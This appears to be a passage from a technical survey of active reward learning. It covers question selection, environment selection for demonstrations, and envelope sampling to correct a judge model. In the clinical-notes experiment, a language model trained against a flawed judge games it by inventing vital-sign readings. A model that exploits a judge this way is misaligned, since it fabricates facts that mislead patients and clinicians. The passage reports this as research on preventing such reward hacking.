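The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

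information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of Alice's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if her reward were known, averaged over the posterior, which comes from the noise in her choices.

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to an overnight penalty of $0 and one of $3, and Alice follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. She then picks the second formula 73% of the time if the penalty is $3 and 12% of the time if it is $0. Averaged over the two penalties, the probability is 43%, so her answer has an entropy of 0.98 bits. Given the penalty, the entropy would be 0.68 bits on average, so the expected information gain is 0.30 bits. If two formulas instead led to flights that Alice values equally under every candidate reward,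 she would pick each half the time and the gain would be zero. A program that asked the question with the least predictable answer would still choose this one, because its answer has an entropy of 1 bit.

Several small questions can also reveal more than one large question. Choosing the best of ten formulas has only ten possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete ranking, which is one of 3,628,800 possible orders. Finding the best question is hard because a pool of 100 formulas contains about 75 million sets of five, so the program builds each set one formula at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. In the experiments, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets.

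A designer may struggle to compare two formulas that differ in many ways, so the paper also tests questions in which the designer adjusts the weights of one to three features while the program fixes the others. The program chooses which features to ask about and what weights to give the rest so that the answer is as informative as possible.

The researchers tested both kinds of question with a simulated designer, on flight bookings and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. The passive method learned more from its first answer, but small questions chosen at random overtook it after as few as five questions. Actively chosen questions did better still, and their lead over random ones grew over time, probably because a random question rarely targets the little uncertainty that remains.

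### Asking again in new environments

All these questions concern one training environment, so the program can't learn from them about a feature that is missing there, such as lava. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the program keeps asking questions after deployment. The agent stores the environments it meets and groups them into batches. For each batch, the program repeatedly selects a question with a high expected information gain across all the environments in the batch, and carries the updated posterior over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously, either by assuming the lowest sampled reward in each state or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the samples.

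In a simulated grid, questions about a single environment brought regret close to zero after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. In the batch method, the designer answers each question separately for every environment in the batch. This method identified the reward with six questions in batches of five environments (30 answers), three questions in batches of five (15 answers), or one question in a batch of ten (10 answers). Liampas also tried one answer for the whole batch, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward.

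In another test, each of six batches introduced new features. The program reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, when it had seen only four of the batches, so it can't have learned the weights of the remaining features from behaviour. It was choosing from a fixed set of candidate rewards, and the weights it had learned may have been enough to single out one candidate, but a real designer's reward might not be in the set.

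While the posterior was still wide, the cautious agent received much less reward than an agent that maximised expected reward, and in some runs it stayed near its starting point.

### Choosing where an expert demonstrates

Rolland and colleagues showed that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward up to a constant, but an expert may have time for only a few demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the environments.

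The learner has a list of environments that share one reward but differ in dynamics. In each round, it picks an environment and receives one or more demonstrations there. It aims to learn a reward with low regret in every environment on the list.

Villin and colleagues measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there depends on the reward. The measure is the second derivative of the best achievable return, including the entropy bonus, with respect to the reward weights. For a single choice between two actions, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert picks the first action. This product is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.02 when the expert picks the same action 98% of the time, because a small change in the reward shifts an even split much more. The second derivative is zero for reward changes that are potential shaping,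 since these don't affect the expert's behaviour.

The value of another demonstration also depends on what the learner already knows. The information gain of an environment P is

g(P) = max over v of (information about v in P) / (information about v so far)

Here v is any combination of reward weights. Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about carpets and 1 unit about glass, and the two don't interact. The table shows what it can learn in two rooms.

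| Room | Carpet information | Glass information | Gain now | Gain after one visit to the glass room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpeted | 5 | 0.2 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5/10.1 = 0.50 |
| Full of glass | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8/1 = 0.80 | 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 |

The learner first requests a demonstration in the room full of glass, although the carpeted room offers more information overall. After that demonstration, the carpeted room has the higher gain.

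This rule targets uncertainty that would change behaviour. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, its regret in an environment is at most a constant times the gain g(P) times the squared size of its confidence region for the reward. This bound is therefore highest in the environment with the highest gain.

Calculating the gain requires knowing how the expert would behave, which depends on the reward being learned. The method therefore starts with a *warm-up*, in which the learner visits the environments in turn until it has enough information about everything they can reveal. After that, it picks the environment with the highest estimated gain in each round. If the warm-up takes no more than half of the n rounds, the learner's worst regret on the list is at most roughly proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations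 roughly halves the bound.

Apart from the warm-up, this rate doesn't depend on the number of listed environments. If only one of 100 environments is informative, a learner that cycles through them uses 99% of its demonstrations on the others. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for whatever can't be learned from the listed environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term.

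Villin and colleagues tested the method on lists of ten randomly generated environments with 20 states each. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst regret over 1,000 new environments. In the first column, the training environments all differed from one another about equally. In the second, some were much more unusual than others.

| Method | Worst regret × 100, evenly varied list | Worst regret × 100, unevenly varied list |
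|---|---|---|
| Active from the first round | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier active method (Buening and colleagues, 2024) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Choosing well matters most when the environments differ unevenly. When they all revealed the same information, active selection had no advantage.

The largest saving came on a list of 100 small mazes, where active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match the regret that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. But this was the version without a warm-up, which the 1/n guarantee doesn't cover. With a warm-up, which took a third of the rounds, active selection caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares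 within reach have the same reward.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner knows or can simulate each environment's dynamics, and that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known level of noise. The simulated experts met these assumptions exactly. Each action in each state had its own feature, so any reward that depends only on the state and action was a weighted sum of the features.

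### Labelling what optimisation would favour

Both kinds of active selection described so far depend on the program's uncertainty. Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues proposed in October 2026, instead targets errors that training would amplify. In their setting, a developer has a cheap judge, such as a language model with a scoring rubric, and can pay experts to label a limited number of outputs. The developer uses these labels to correct the judge, then trains a model on the corrected scores.

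Envelope sampling treats a reward as plausible if it differs from the current judge by no more than a chosen amount. For each output, the method finds the highest probability that a model optimised on any plausible reward would give that output. These maximum probabilities are the *envelope*, and the method samples outputs for labelling in proportion to them.

Let s be an output's probability after optimisation against the current judge, β the optimisation strength, and σ the most that a plausible reward can raise this output's score relative to the others. Then

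envelope = s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−βσ))

The table applies this to three outputs with β = 5 and σ = 1.

| Output | Probability after optimising against the judge | Envelope | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.9% | 1.00 | 58% |
| B | 1% | 0.60 | 35% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.13 | 7% |

If the judge scored B one point higher, B's probability would rise from 1% to 60%, so envelope sampling gives B about a third of the labels. The choice of labels affects the coverage factor in the regret bound. If the developer labelled outputs in proportion to the second column, the factor could reach 129, because C could become 129 times as common as it was in the labelled data. With envelope sampling, the factor is at most 1.73, the sum of the envelope column. Dandapanthula and colleagues use a 1987 theorem by Yuri Shtarkov to show that no other way of sampling has a lower maximum.

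They also extend their two-output model to include many kinds of bad output, with each label correcting the judge on only one kind, and calculate how many labels the method needs. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, which together make up 1% of the original model's outputs. The judge scores them at +1 instead of −1, and the optimisation strength is 10.

| Sampling method | Labels | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
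|---|---|---|
| Envelope | About 19,800 | The judge is right about every kind, and bad outputs almost disappear |
| Typical outputs | 186,000 | At least about 73% of the optimised model's outputs are still bad |
| Any method | 1,800 | At least about 73% are still bad |

The last row shows that no sampling method could succeed with a tenth of the envelope's labels, though a better method might need fewer than 19,800. The numbers are high because each kind needs its own label. If experts or a program can infer a rule from a few examples, far fewer labels may be enough.

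The developer must first optimise a model against the uncorrected judge to find out which outputs it favours. A program can then sample from this model and keep rare outputs more often than common ones. This can be extremely slow if the plausible errors are large. In some simulations, the program would have had to generate more than 10⁴⁰ outputs for each one it kept. The model can also be trained to produce envelope samples directly, using a bonus for rare outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown that this works for small sets of possible outputs, but have not yet shown that it works for language models.

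### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

In the main experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge, another language model, scored each note for completeness. It gave full marks to a note with precise readings for blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, although the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal. Invented details like these were rare before training.

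GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger language model, supplied the expert labels. Another version of GPT-5.6 rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The note-writing model was then trained on the revised judge, and the whole procedure was repeated three times.

| Measure | Before training | Rubric revised with typical notes | Rubric revised with envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
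| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Both trained models did better on the original judge after training, but only the one whose rubric came from typical notes did so by inventing many more readings. Envelope sampling prevented this, although the small rise in quality over the untrained model is within the margin of error. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, as the 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

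Eight labels were enough here because the program that rewrote the rubric could turn one invented blood pressure into a general rule. With envelope samples, the revised rubric required a score of zero for any invented set of readings, whereas with typical notes the revised rubrics only reduced the score.

Dandapanthula and colleagues did about as well with a simpler method, labelling outputs from the model optimised against the original judge without favouring rare ones. After half as much training, 1 of 192 notes contained three or more invented readings, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for typical notes. Most of the benefit therefore came from labelling what optimisation produces.

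The extra weight on rare outputs helps when the judge overrates several errors by different amounts. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The optimised model mostly produced the first, so labelling the model's outputs corrected only that error and left regret above 3.4. Envelope sampling had reduced regret from about 4.0 to below 0.2 after 64 labels.

The second experiment used the trivia questions described earlier, where the flawed judge had raised the share of wrong answers to 37.7%. After 256 labels on typical answers, the share was still 33.5%. With labels on the optimised model's answers it was 4.8%, and with envelope sampling it was 2.1%.

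There were only 116 possible answers, so many of these labels were repeats. Envelope sampling needed 450 draws on average to draw every answer at least once, and typical sampling needed more than 14,000. A developer who skipped repeats would pay for at most 116 labels under either method. With 58 different answers labelled, the share of wrong answers was 19.4% for envelope sampling and 36.9% for typical sampling. This comparison is a fairer measure of the saving in human work when answers repeat, but long texts such as clinical notes almost never repeat.

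### False assumptions and wrong answers

These methods all search within an assumed set of rewards, and a well-chosen question can't reveal that the set is wrong. Suppose Alice minds flying overnight only if she also has to change planes. If the program asks her about flights B and C, which both have a stop, it will learn that she dislikes overnight flights. If it also assumes that each feature has a fixed weight, it will then avoid non-stop overnight flights that she would like.

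*Active Inverse Reward Design* tested a case in which the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program modelled it as a simple weighted sum. The posterior narrowed around a wrong reward and regret in new environments stayed high, so the falling uncertainty was not a sign of progress. When the researchers included combinations in the model, the same simple questions led to much better rewards.

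A missing feature also distorts how Villin and colleagues' method chooses environments. If an expert drives more slowly near children but the features don't include children, the method calculates no more gain from a street with a school than from an otherwise identical street without one. It therefore doesn't favour the demonstration that would expose its mistake.

Envelope sampling makes the weaker assumption that the judge's error is limited in size. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. They suggest using the judge's typical error on the optimised model's outputs to set one of the limits, but estimating that error also requires expert labels. In their simulations, they set the limits using the true reward. The method also never samples an output that the original model can't produce.

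The methods also depend on the accuracy of the answers they receive. In the flight example, Alice picks the wrong formula 27% of the time if her β is 1. If the program also assumes a β of 1, one wrong answer leads it to assign a 77% probability to her not minding overnight flights. If it assumes a β of 5, that probability rises to 99%. It would then estimate little benefit from asking about overnight flights again, so the mistake could last. Villin and colleagues allow for an expert who pursues a slightly wrong reward, but this leaves an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

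People may also be least reliable on the questions that are most informative for a program, because these often involve unusual options or options that are all bad. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because they used programs in place of designers and demonstrators, with the level of noise that the learners assumed, and a language model in place of physicians. If real physicians were also impressed by precise but invented readings, their labels would confirm the judge's error no matter which notes they reviewed.
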